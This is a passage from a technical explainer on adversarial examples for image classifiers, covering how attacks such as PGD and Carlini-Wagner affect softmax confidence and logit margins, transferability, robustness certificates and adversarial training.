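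Fragile and robust networks would both show this low confidence under FAB. They would differ in the size of the perturbation FAB finds, and one run gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

### Attacks that use the whole budget

PGD instead fixes the perturbation budget and raises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, as far as it can. This loss has no upper limit. Once the wrong class is well ahead in a two-class model, each extra logit of lead adds about 1 to the loss, so the attack continues after the prediction flips until it runs out of steps or can't increase the loss further within the budget.

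Kalita and Singh found that the effect of a PGD attack on confidence depends strongly on its budget. They measured how often a random clean image had higher confidence than a random attacked image, which is the AUROC (0.5 would mean that confidence does not distinguish the two groups). It was 0.370 at a budget of 2/255, 0.105 at 4/255 and 0.023 at 8/255. At the largest budget, the classifier was therefore more confident on the attacked image about 98% of the time.

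The 99.3% confidence for "gibbon" in the panda example also came from an attack with a fixed budget. DeepFool would have stopped with the top two classes nearly tied on the same photo and network. Confidence still depends on the model when the attack and budget are the same. In Goodfellow and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, the maxout network's wrong answers had higher confidence than the shallow classifier's.

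A targeted attack with cross-entropy minimises $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the class the attacker wants. This loss cannot fall below zero, so it levels off after the attack succeeds, unlike the untargeted loss. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tracked the logits of 50 attacked images on a ResNet-50. The target's average lead over the 20 strongest other classes rose quickly, then stayed at around 10 as further steps lowered the top logits together. When the attack raised the target's logit instead, the lead kept growing, although a lead of 10 already gives 99.995% confidence with two classes.

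### Choosing the lead in advance

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced an objective that lets the attacker choose how far ahead the wrong class should finish. Their $\ell_2$ attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c\, f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The difference inside $f$ is how far the target class trails the highest-scoring other class, and it is negative when the target leads. κ (kappa) is the required lead. Once the target leads by κ, $f$ cannot fall any further, so only a smaller perturbation can improve the objective. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack finds a suitable value by trial.

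Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main experiments, which again produces near-ties. Because the wrong class wins so narrowly, rounding the altered pixels to whole 8-bit values can weaken the attack. They recommend repairing it, where necessary, by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

The guarantee that κ provides follows from the rule that probability ratios depend only on logit differences. If the target leads every other class by at least κ, then

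$$\frac{p_t}{p_i} = e^{z_t - z_i} \ge e^{\kappa} \quad \text{for every } i \neq t$$

Each of the other $K - 1$ classes has at most $e^{-\kappa} p_t$, and all the probabilities sum to one, so

$$p_t \ge \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-\kappa}}$$

| κ | Target at least this many times as probable as any other class | Minimum confidence, 2 classes | Minimum confidence, 10 classes | Minimum confidence, 1,000 classes |
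|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 94.3% | 12.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.96% | 95.7% |
| 20 | 485 million | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | 99.9998% |

The confidence is 12.9% only if the logits of all 999 other classes are exactly 5 below that of the predicted class. If only one class is that close and the rest are negligible, the confidence is 99.3%. To guarantee 99% confidence on ImageNet, an attacker needs a κ of about 11.5.

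A larger lead takes a larger perturbation. In a linear model, the size grows in proportion to the clean margin plus κ. The earlier two-class example with 3,072 pixel values and a clean margin of 4 shows what each objective would produce on one image:

| Objective | Change to each pixel value | Lead of the wrong class | Confidence in the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 6.6/255 | 0 | 50% |
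| DeepFool | 6.8/255 | 0.08 | 52% |
| Cross-entropy, budget 8/255 | 8/255 | 0.82 | 69% |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 5 | 14.9/255 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Cross-entropy, budget 16/255 | 16/255 | 5.64 | 99.6% |

κ is measured in units of the network's own logits, so the same κ can be easy to reach on one network and impossible on another. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) criticises κ for this reason, since rescaling a network's parameters can change κ without changing any prediction.

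A medical example shows how far the useful range of κ can shift. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that rates how visible an object is in a CT scan. The network outputs a single number between 0 and 1, which they converted into scores for four classes. The attack's success rate stayed nearly constant up to a κ of about 0.5, because its ordinary solutions already gave the wrong class a larger lead than κ required. Above that, the success rate dropped sharply because the scores could not move any further apart.

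### Why very different attacks can all show 100%

An attack changes a classifier's confidence noticeably only within a limited range of logit differences. In a two-class model, increasing the logit difference by 9.2 raises a class's probability from 1% to 99%, and any further increase adds less than one percentage point. Carlini and Wagner measured the logits along the path from a clean image to its adversarial copy, using 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target class's logit rose almost in a straight line, with a correlation above 0.9, so its probability followed an S-shaped curve that flattens at the top.

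Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, criticised calling an adversarial example strong when the attacked network is confident in it. They started with a photo of an arctic fox, which a ResNet-50 labelled correctly with 99% confidence, and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the logit of "radio". Three of the resulting images had top logits of roughly 100, 500 and 4,000, but all three had a confidence of 1 because they were far along the flat part of the softmax curve. The highest logit from any image in the ImageNet validation set was about 52, and the highest for "radio" was about 23.

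The confidence is exactly 1 because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, a lead of about 24 over every other class is always enough to make the confidence round to 1 in a 1,000-class model, compared with about 17 in a two-class model. In 64-bit arithmetic, the figure for 1,000 classes is about 44.

More precision would not make the confidence figure much more useful. When the top logit leads by 100, the other classes have a total probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁴¹, so the confidences for leads of 100 and 1,000 would first differ at about the 40th decimal place. The logarithms of the losing classes' probabilities still show the lead, provided the software computes them directly from the logits.

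Ozbulak and his co-authors limited the perturbation only by keeping pixel values between 0 and 255, so we can't infer from a top logit of 4,000 what an attack could achieve within a limit of 8/255. They expected that penalizing the size of the change would not affect the logits, but did not test this in the experiment.

Their follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), used more standard attacks. It ran 100 steps of a repeated fast gradient sign attack and of the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 40, on 1,000 images each. Under both, a ResNet-50's confidence jumped to about 100% within a few steps while the top logit kept climbing. The flattening therefore also occurs with attacks that take the size of the change into account, though κ = 40 itself requires a logit lead well beyond the point where rounding sets in. The paper also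 proposed using abnormally high logits to detect attacks.

### Keeping confidence low by raising two classes

An attacker can also hide a large change behind a modest confidence. In a second experiment, Ozbulak and his co-authors raised the logits of two wrong classes at once, always giving the bigger push to whichever was behind. When both are far above the other 998, those others have almost no probability, and the softmax reduces to

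$$p_1 \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_1 - z_2)}}$$

When two logits are far above the rest, confidence depends only on the gap between them. A gap of 0.4 gives a confidence of 60%, whether the pair is 20 or 200 above the other logits. If the highest logit then rises by 50 and the second by 50.2, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and confidence falls to 55%. Raising more classes together lowers confidence further. If ten classes tie far above the rest, each has a probability of 10%.

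The researchers made these images on VGG-16 and tested whether they also fooled a ResNet-50. VGG-16's average confidence stayed near 60% throughout, while the share of images that fooled the ResNet-50 kept rising. With the single-class attack, confidence was close to 100% almost from the start, so it did not rise with that attack's share either.

The experiment shows that confidence and transfer can diverge, but it is weaker evidence of how often they do. The researchers adjusted the size of the pushes to keep confidence between 50% and 100%. They also removed the 200 to 500 images out of 2,500 that had not transferred after 500 steps, so the remaining images were bound to reach 100% transfer. The perturbation had no limit, so later images may have transferred better simply because they had changed more.

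The top logit is an unreliable substitute for confidence. Ozbulak and colleagues found that the average logits fell quickly as the attack raised more classes together.

### Confidence and transfer in newer work

A larger lead helps a perturbation transfer, even when confidence can barely rise further. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks, each on half of the MNIST digits, and attacked one of them with different values of κ. The share of attacks that also fooled the other network rose linearly from κ = 0 and reached nearly 100% at κ = 20. With ten classes, a κ of 9.1 already guarantees 99.9% confidence, so more than half of the rise in transfer came after confidence had reached that level.

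Weng and colleagues found the same pattern for targeted attacks on ImageNet. Attacks that kept widening the lead on a ResNet-50 were much more likely to make VGG-16 choose the target class than attacks whose lead stalled at 10. Dividing the logits by 5 or 20 inside the loss also kept the lead growing, because the loss then doesn't level off until the lead is 5 or 20 times as large. According to *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), the best divisor is 5 for ResNet-50 and 10 for DenseNet-121, while VGG-16 does better with a divisor that adapts to the current lead.

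*Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization* (2025), which concerns aerial and satellite images, drops cross-entropy because the softmax saturates, and instead lowers the correct class's logit directly.

The arithmetic part of Ozbulak and colleagues' finding holds for any current model that produces its probabilities with a softmax. The evidence on transfer is less direct. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared over a hundred attacks under common conditions. The table below covers four of them, all run against a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy loss and a budget of 16/255. It gives the percentage of 1,000 images that each network then misclassified. ViT and Swin are vision transformers.

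| Attack | ResNet-50 (attacked) | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| The same in ten small steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Ten steps with momentum, which carries over earlier gradients | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| GRA, a later gradient-based attack | 97.5 | 84.6 | 46.3 | 70.9 |

Going from one step to ten doubled the success rate on the attacked network and lowered it on the other three. GRA fooled slightly fewer images on ResNet-50 than the plain ten-step attack, but six times as many on ViT. Wang and colleagues report success rates, not confidences, but multi-step attacks usually bring the attacked network close to 100% confidence in the wrong answer, so differences in confidence are unlikely to explain a gap of that size. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise reports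 that transfer can drop substantially while success on the attacked model stays high.

A theoretical result suggests when confidence should matter. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* derives a lower bound on the share of models that an image with a given target will fool:

$$T \ge 1 - \frac{2D}{\gamma^2}$$

Here γ is the target class's margin, and $D$ limits how much the models' outputs differ on average. A wider margin improves the guarantee, but the form of the bound suggests that γ is a difference between probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. If so, the guarantee stops improving once the target class has nearly all the probability, and after that it depends on how similar the models are. For a single image, the outcome may be close to unpredictable. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), which tested attacks on 100 target models, describes the exact position of the boundary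 as somewhat chaotic.

Attackers can also target confidence itself. Obadinma (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, raised or lowered the confidence of convolutional and attention-based networks without changing their predicted labels. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) attacked the confidence of two models that answer questions about images, Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-OV-7B. The AUROC of the probabilities that a model gives to the words of its answer fell by 0.444 to 0.760 on the attacked model, but by at most 0.051 on other models shown the same images.

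## What the logit margin says about distance to the decision boundary

To flip an image, an attacker has to move it at least as far as its input margin, the distance in pixel space to the nearest decision boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* that computing this distance exactly is intractable for deep networks. The logit margin takes only one pass through the network to compute, but it can stand in for the distance only when something limits how fast the logits change as the pixel values change.

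### A flip needs a large enough change in the logits

Kalita and Singh prove an inequality that holds for any classifier and any change to the image. Let $z$ be the clean logits, $z'$ the logits after the change, and $\Delta = z' - z$ the difference between the two lists. If the predicted class flips, the clean logit margin γ satisfies

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\, \lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

To see why, call the original winner $a$ and the class that catches up with it $b$. Before the change, $a$ leads $b$ by at least γ, because no class scores higher than the runner-up except the winner. After the change, $z_b + \Delta_b$ is at least $z_a + \Delta_a$. Rearranging gives

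$$\gamma \le z_a - z_b \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$$

The absolute changes in the two logits, $|\Delta_a|$ and $|\Delta_b|$, must therefore sum to at least γ. For any numbers $s$ and $t$, $(s+t)^2$ is at most $2(s^2+t^2)$, because the difference is $(s-t)^2$. So $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$ is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times $\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2}$. The latter square root is at most the length of Δ, which also includes the changes to the other logits.

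The constant $\sqrt{2}$ cannot be any smaller. The cat photo with logits (6, 4, 1, 0) has a margin of 2. Lowering the "cat" logit by 1 and raising the "dog" logit by 1 produces a tie at 5. This change has length $\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying that length by the constant gives exactly 2, the margin.

A large change in the logits doesn't imply a flip, though. Adding 10 to all four logits is a change of length 20, but it leaves the margin unchanged. Removing such shared shifts first can only tighten the inequality, but with many classes it can still be very loose. If each of 1,000 logits moves up or down by 0.1, the length of the change is 3.2, and the inequality doesn't rule out a flip at any margin up to 4.5. But two logits that move by 0.1 each can close a gap of at most 0.2, so the sum $|\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$ is the better measure in that case.

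### Adding a limit on how fast the logits change

The inequality says nothing about pixels until one knows how far a given change to the image can move the logits. The Lipschitz constant $L$ supplies this. It is the smallest number for which moving any image by an $\ell_2$ distance $d$ never moves the logits by more than $Ld$. A perturbation of length ε then moves the logits by at most $L\varepsilon$, so it can cause a flip only if γ is at most $\sqrt{2} L \varepsilon$. Every perturbation shorter than

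$$\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{2}\, L}$$

leaves the prediction unchanged. This is a certificate, meaning a guarantee against every possible attack within the stated distance. Doubling all the logits doubles both γ and $L$, so the certified distance stays the same.

The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) credits the certificate to Tsuzuku and co-authors (2018), who also used it in training. They added $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every wrong class's logit, where $c$ is the distance they wanted to guarantee. To keep its training loss low, the network then had to give the correct class a lead of at least that size.

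$L$ is hard to find. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper limit on $L$ for the whole network. If each of 20 layers can stretch a change by a factor of up to 1.5, the product is about 3,300, and a logit margin of 10 certifies a distance of only 0.002. The real distance may be much greater, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

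A change within an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image. Certifying an image against all such changes takes a logit margin of about 2.5 times $L$. Some designers keep $L$ at 1 by building the network from orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of a change. A margin of about 2.5 is then enough, but Luo and colleagues note that keeping every layer's Lipschitz constant so low can limit what a network can express. They also report that standard transformer attention has no finite constant over all possible inputs. A vision transformer therefore needs either a redesigned attention operation or a constant that holds only near the image.

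Kalita and Singh show that a bound of the form $\min(1, 2L\varepsilon/\gamma)$ on the probability of a flip adds nothing to the certificate. The bound is meant to cover margins too small for a guarantee, but it falls below 1 only when the margin is already large enough for the certificate to rule out a flip.

### Why a large margin can sit next to the boundary

An image with a larger logit margin can be closer to the decision boundary if its margin falls more steeply, as in the made-up linear models with 3,072 inputs. A margin of 10 that falls steadily by 1,000 per unit of $\ell_2$ distance reaches zero at a distance of 0.01, while a margin of 2 that falls by 20 per unit reaches zero at 0.1.

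Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that nothing in the definition of the margin prevents this. They build a two-class model whose logits at an image $x$ near a chosen image $x_0$ are

$$z_1(x) = A - n\,\langle x - x_0,\, u\rangle, \qquad z_2(x) = 0$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and the angle brackets measure how far $x$ has moved along it. At $x_0$ the margin is $A$ and the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-A})$. Moving along $u$ lowers the margin at the rate $n$. Since $A$ and $n$ are free choices, the margin can be as large as one likes, the loss as close to zero as one likes, and the local change as steep as one likes.

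The boundary in this model is at a distance of $A/n$, so a large margin and a steep slope do not by themselves put it nearby. Choosing $n$ much larger than $A$ brings it close. The construction proves that such models exist, but it uses a linear function and does not show how often training produces them.

Asante and colleagues also ran a practical comparison. Adversarial training is expensive, so some developers attack only part of each batch of training images, and they need a way to pick that part. One method picks by logit margin. Asante and colleagues instead picked the images with the highest value of

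$$\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(\tilde x) \rVert_2}{\lVert x - \tilde x \rVert_2 + \eta}$$

where $\tilde x$ is a flipped, cropped or partly erased copy of the image and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This score estimates a slope and ignores the margin. When they attacked 20% of each batch, the trained networks had these accuracies under PGD with 50 steps:

| How the attacked images were picked | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
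|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 91.8% | 32.0% | 10.2% | 8.8% |
| By logit margin | 91.6% | 31.9% | 12.8% | 5.9% |
| By change in the logits | 93.5% | 38.5% | 18.3% | 12.9% |

Choosing training images by margin beat choosing them at random only on CIFAR-100. This is only indirect evidence that the slope contains information the margin doesn't, because the most useful image for training may not be the one closest to the boundary. The score also estimates the local slope only roughly, because a flipped or cropped copy is usually far from the original in pixel space.

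### Margin consistency in robust networks

Whether the logit margin tracks distance in real networks is a matter for measurement. Ngnawé and colleagues call a model margin-consistent if the two margins put all images in the same order. With $d_{\text{in}}$ for the input margin and $d_{\text{out}}$ for the logit margin, this means that for any images $x_1$ and $x_2$

$$d_{\text{in}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{in}}(x_2) \iff d_{\text{out}}(x_1) \le d_{\text{out}}(x_2)$$

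The definition requires logit margins and distances to the decision boundary to rank images in the same order, but not to be proportional. This condition is provably necessary and sufficient for using the logit margin to find fragile images, meaning those that some perturbation within a given budget can flip. If the orders agree, the logit margin of the fragile image furthest from the boundary is a cut-off that perfectly separates fragile from robust images. If the orders disagree for even one pair, then for some budget the image with the larger logit margin is fragile and the other is robust, so any cut-off that flags the fragile image also flags the robust one.

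A Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that images with larger logit margins are farther from the decision boundary. Suppose the logit margin can change by at most 10 per unit of distance, and two images are 1 and 2 units from the boundary. Their margins can be at most 10 and 20, so they could be 8 and 5, which would give the closer image the larger margin. In such a network, a large margin guarantees that the boundary is far away, but an image with a small margin may also be far from it.

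The experiments covered 32 networks that various research groups had trained to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the input margin of each of the 10,000 test images by running FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack, without a budget. These estimates are upper limits on the true distances. As a check, they compared the share of test images that were correctly classified and had an estimated distance above 8/255 with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100.

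They compared the two orders with the Kendall correlation, which is the share of image pairs that both measures rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. A correlation of 0.75 means the measures rank about 87.5% of pairs the same way. The correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the 32 networks.

The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 networks, one with a correlation of 0.28, trained with the method from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma et al., 2018), and one with a correlation of 0.43, trained with the method from Xu et al. (2023). The table gives the results for all the $\ell_\infty$ networks, with the budget for a fragile image set at 8/255. The last column shows how many robust images a cut-off wrongly flags when it is high enough to catch 95% of the fragile ones.

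| Networks | Kendall correlation | AUROC for finding fragile images | Robust images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 0.930 to 0.979 | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 0.944 to 0.980 | 12% to 30% |
| Ding and colleagues' network | 0.28 | 0.675 | 83% |
| Xu and co-authors' network | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83% |

In most of these networks, the logit margin is a good indicator of which images are fragile. The distance to the boundary is roughly the margin divided by its slope, so the close agreement between distance and margin suggests that the slope varies much less from image to image than the margin does, or at least doesn't vary in a way that disrupts the images' ranking. The result also held outside the main tests, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.78 for five ImageNet networks with a budget of 4/255 and 0.66 to 0.80 for ten CIFAR-10 networks trained against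 $\ell_2$ attacks.

Both exceptions come from training methods that try to increase the input margin directly. Ding and colleagues do so by minimising the loss at the nearest point where an attack succeeds. Such training doesn't always break the link between the input margin and the logits, since the $\ell_2$ version of Ding and colleagues' network had a correlation of 0.66. Low robustness doesn't explain the exceptions either. Xu and co-authors' network had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, among the highest in the group, while a CIFAR-100 network with a robust accuracy of only 19.0% had a correlation of 0.83.

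The last layer's geometry does not explain the exceptions either. A network computes its logits from a list of features, and in the space of those features every boundary between two classes is flat. The exact distance to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ in that space is the difference between their logits divided by $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$, where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. Using this distance instead of the logit margin raised the correlation only from 0.28 to 0.32 for one exception and from 0.43 to 0.45 for the other.

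The features still contained some of the missing information. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network on 5,000 images, a fifth of them held out for validation, to predict the input margin from the features alone. Its predictions correlated with the input margins at 0.57 and 0.62 for the two exceptions, and the AUROC for finding fragile images rose to 0.885 and 0.937.

For the other networks, they suggest that the layers before the logits roughly preserve distances in the directions that lead to the boundary. In support, they measured the feature-space distance between an image and its nearest adversarial copy, and found that it correlated with both the input margin and the logit margin.

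The logit margin below which an image should count as fragile differs greatly between networks, so margins from two models are not comparable. To catch 95% of fragile CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, the cut-off had to be 11.0 for a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method but only 1.2 for another robust network. An image with a margin of 5 would count as fragile in the first network and robust in the second. Setting the cut-off therefore requires attacking a sample of images on each network. Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random images on each network, then used the logit margins to estimate its robust accuracy on all 10,000 without attacking the rest. The estimates were close for the consistent networks and poor for the two exceptions.

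Ngnawé and colleagues did not test undefended networks. An attack with a budget of 8/255 flips practically every image such a network classifies correctly, which leaves almost no robust images to separate from the fragile ones. One could still rank the images by their tiny distances to the boundary and compare that ranking with their logit margins, but Ngnawé and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their correlations are therefore not evidence that a confident image is further from the boundary in an undefended network.

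The logit margin is also a poor check on images that an attacker may already have altered. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the margins of FAB's adversarial images were well below the cut-offs, but FAB is designed to produce near-ties. An attack that uses all the perturbation it is allowed can give the wrong class a margin well above the cut-offs.

Training for too long might also weaken the property. When training continues after a network fits all its training images, the features of each class tend to bunch around a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Perfect collapse would erase the differences between images that carry the information about distance. Ngnawé and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

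In a later medical application, *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity*, Sabouri Rad, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on 143 microscope slides of lung tumours and gave extra weight to slides with small logit margins. They report Kendall correlations of 0.88 in training and 0.64 in validation between the logits and the features from which the last layer computes them. These correlations don't measure how far a slide is from the boundary in pixel space, so the paper gives less support than its title suggests for using the logit margin to estimate that distance.

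### A no-flip certificate for mild image changes

Kalita and Singh measure how far the logits move, so they don't need a Lipschitz constant. Their certificate covers six mild changes: a rotation of 2°, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint random noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. For each image in a calibration set, they apply all six, find the longest change in the logits, and multiply its length by $\sqrt{2}$ to get $R$. By the flip inequality, an image whose margin exceeds its own $R$ cannot flip under any of the six.

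The next step sets one threshold for new images, so nobody has to apply the six changes to them. With 1,000 calibration images and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 951st smallest value of $R$. A new image from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and its $R$ exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the last 50, which has a chance of just under 5%. The rule certifies a new image if its clean logit margin is above the threshold. A certified image can flip only if its $R$ is also above the threshold, so the chance that an image is both certified and flipped is below 5%. The calibration images need no labels, because $R$ depends only on the logits.

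The tests paired seven networks with four datasets and repeated each pairing with three random seeds, for a total of 84 runs. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and only their last layer was retrained for the new classes.

| Allowed rate | Images certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run | Accuracy on certified images | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
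| 1% | 12.6% | below 0.01% | 0.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

The share of all images that were both certified and flipped stayed within the allowed level in all 84 runs. At the 5% level, only about one in a thousand certified images flipped. The guarantee is much weaker than that, because it limits flips as a share of all images, not of certified ones. With 23.2% of images certified, a 5% limit would allow more than a fifth of the certified images to flip.

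Some of the successes were also inevitable. At the 5% level, the rule certified an average of 1.2% of CIFAR-10 images for convolutional networks, so failures among them could not reach 5% of all images. The certificate was more useful on STL-10, a set of larger photos, where it covered 63.5% of images for transformers.

These networks had no defence against attacks, but the margin still predicted well which images flipped under mild changes. Kalita and Singh found almost no correlation between an image's margin and how far its logits moved, so the images that flipped were mostly those with small margins.

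Pixel distance was a worse guide, because the kind of change mattered more than its size. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression moved images by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 9.3, measured at the networks' input size, while extra brightness moved them by 19.1. Yet compression flipped 21.7% of the convolutional networks' predictions, and brightness flipped only 2.8%.

The certificate doesn't cover adversarial attacks. Its threshold is based on how far six fixed changes move the logits, while an attacker searches for the change that moves them most in a harmful direction. Recalibrating on attacked images would extend the guarantee only to the attack used. Even without an attack, a threshold calibrated on images from one source can work poorly on images from another. When Kalita and Singh applied thresholds from clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones, the rule certified at most 0.8% of the corrupted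 images, and none of those flipped.

### Certificates from votes under random noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every $\ell_2$ attack within a known distance without using the logits at all. It replaces the classifier with a vote. The classifier labels many copies of an image, each with fresh bell-curve noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and the most common label becomes the prediction. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label and $p_B$ the probability for the next most common. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

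$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the outcome of the vote. Here $R$ is a distance in pixel space, and Φ again gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a value.

The formula follows from the flat boundary used earlier to relate error rates under noise to distance. If class $A$ fills one side of a flat boundary, moving the image a distance $d$ straight towards the boundary lowers $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ by $d/\sigma$. No other shape lets $p_A$ fall faster, and for the same reason $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ can rise by at most $d/\sigma$. The two probabilities therefore cannot become equal until $2d/\sigma$ equals the initial gap between $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$.

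With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, and the certified distance is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, this distance changes every value by about 3/255. Noise with σ = 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 128 steps on the 8-bit scale, so a network usually needs training on similarly noisy images before it can label 90% of the noisy copies the same way.

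The numbers $p_A$ and $p_B$ are label frequencies, not softmax probabilities. Each noisy copy counts once, however confident the classifier is about its label. If a classifier gives "cat" a softmax probability of 51% on every noisy copy of a photo, it labels every copy "cat", and $p_A$ is close to 1. Suppose a second classifier gives "cat" 99.9% on six copies out of ten and "dog" 99.9% on the other four. Its $p_A$ is only 0.6, and with σ = 0.5 its certified distance is 0.13.

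Putting softmax values into the formula would produce a meaningless result. A two-class model with 90% confidence on the clean image would appear to have a certified distance of 0.64. Doubling its logits would raise the confidence to 98.8% and the apparent distance to 1.1, although rescaling the logits changes neither the decision boundary nor the vote.

The certificate uses a cautious lower limit for $p_A$ because one can only estimate the frequencies from a finite number of copies. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993. With σ = 0.5 and all the remaining probability assigned to a single rival class, this limit certifies a distance of about 1.6. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the original network may still have a boundary very close to the clean image.

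### Boundary distances in many directions

The input margin describes only the nearest boundary. In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) measured the distance to the boundary in many directions. From each CIFAR-10 image, they moved along 1,000 random orthogonal directions, checking the predicted class at regular steps until it changed. For handwritten digits, they used 784 directions and searched both ways along each. They recorded the new class and the distance at which the change occurred.

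The decision boundary near adversarial images was very different from the boundary near clean images. An image from the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 was close to the boundary in most directions, and the class on the other side was usually the correct one, so a small random change often restores the right label. Cao and Gong (2017) had used this in an earlier defence that takes a majority vote over slightly altered copies of the image, though without a certificate. In He and colleagues' tests on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the vote corrected 71% of these adversarial images.

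He and colleagues then designed an attack to defeat the vote. It required the classifier to give the wrong label at the adversarial image and at 19 points around it. The vote's accuracy fell to 5%, although the average perturbation grew only from 0.82 to 1.13 grey levels. A classifier given only the boundary distances and neighbouring classes around each image could still tell the new adversarial images from clean ones with 90.4% accuracy. He and colleagues tested a few specific attacks and left open whether a more sophisticated one could imitate a clean image's surroundings.

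Distance to the boundary in random directions can also be a misleading measure of robustness to attacks. On the handwritten digits, adversarial training brought the boundary closer to clean images in random directions, yet it cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method from 91% to 6%. On CIFAR-10, it moved the boundary further away in random directions, and the smallest change that the Carlini-Wagner attack found also grew, from an average of 0.82 grey levels to 3.83.

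## How adversarial training changes confidence

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from most images, but it also makes a network less confident about clean images. Both effects occur because adversarial training computes the cross-entropy loss at an attacked copy of each image instead of at the clean image, as ordinary training does.

### A margin counts only if it survives the attack

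Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the loss under attack for a two-class linear model. The worst perturbation within an $\ell_\infty$ budget lowers the true-class margin $m$ by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, so the loss becomes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(m - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1)}\right)$$

Ordinary training can keep lowering its loss on correctly classified images by making all the weights larger, since the clean margins grow in proportion. Larger weights also give the attacker more to take away. The three made-up linear models with 3,072 inputs show the difference under a budget of 8/255:

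| Clean margin | Size of each weight | Loss at the clean image | Loss at the worst perturbed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.018 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 38.2 |

The model with a margin of 10 has the lowest clean loss and by far the highest loss under attack. The model with the smallest weights has almost the same loss under attack as on clean inputs, because the attack barely reduces its margin.

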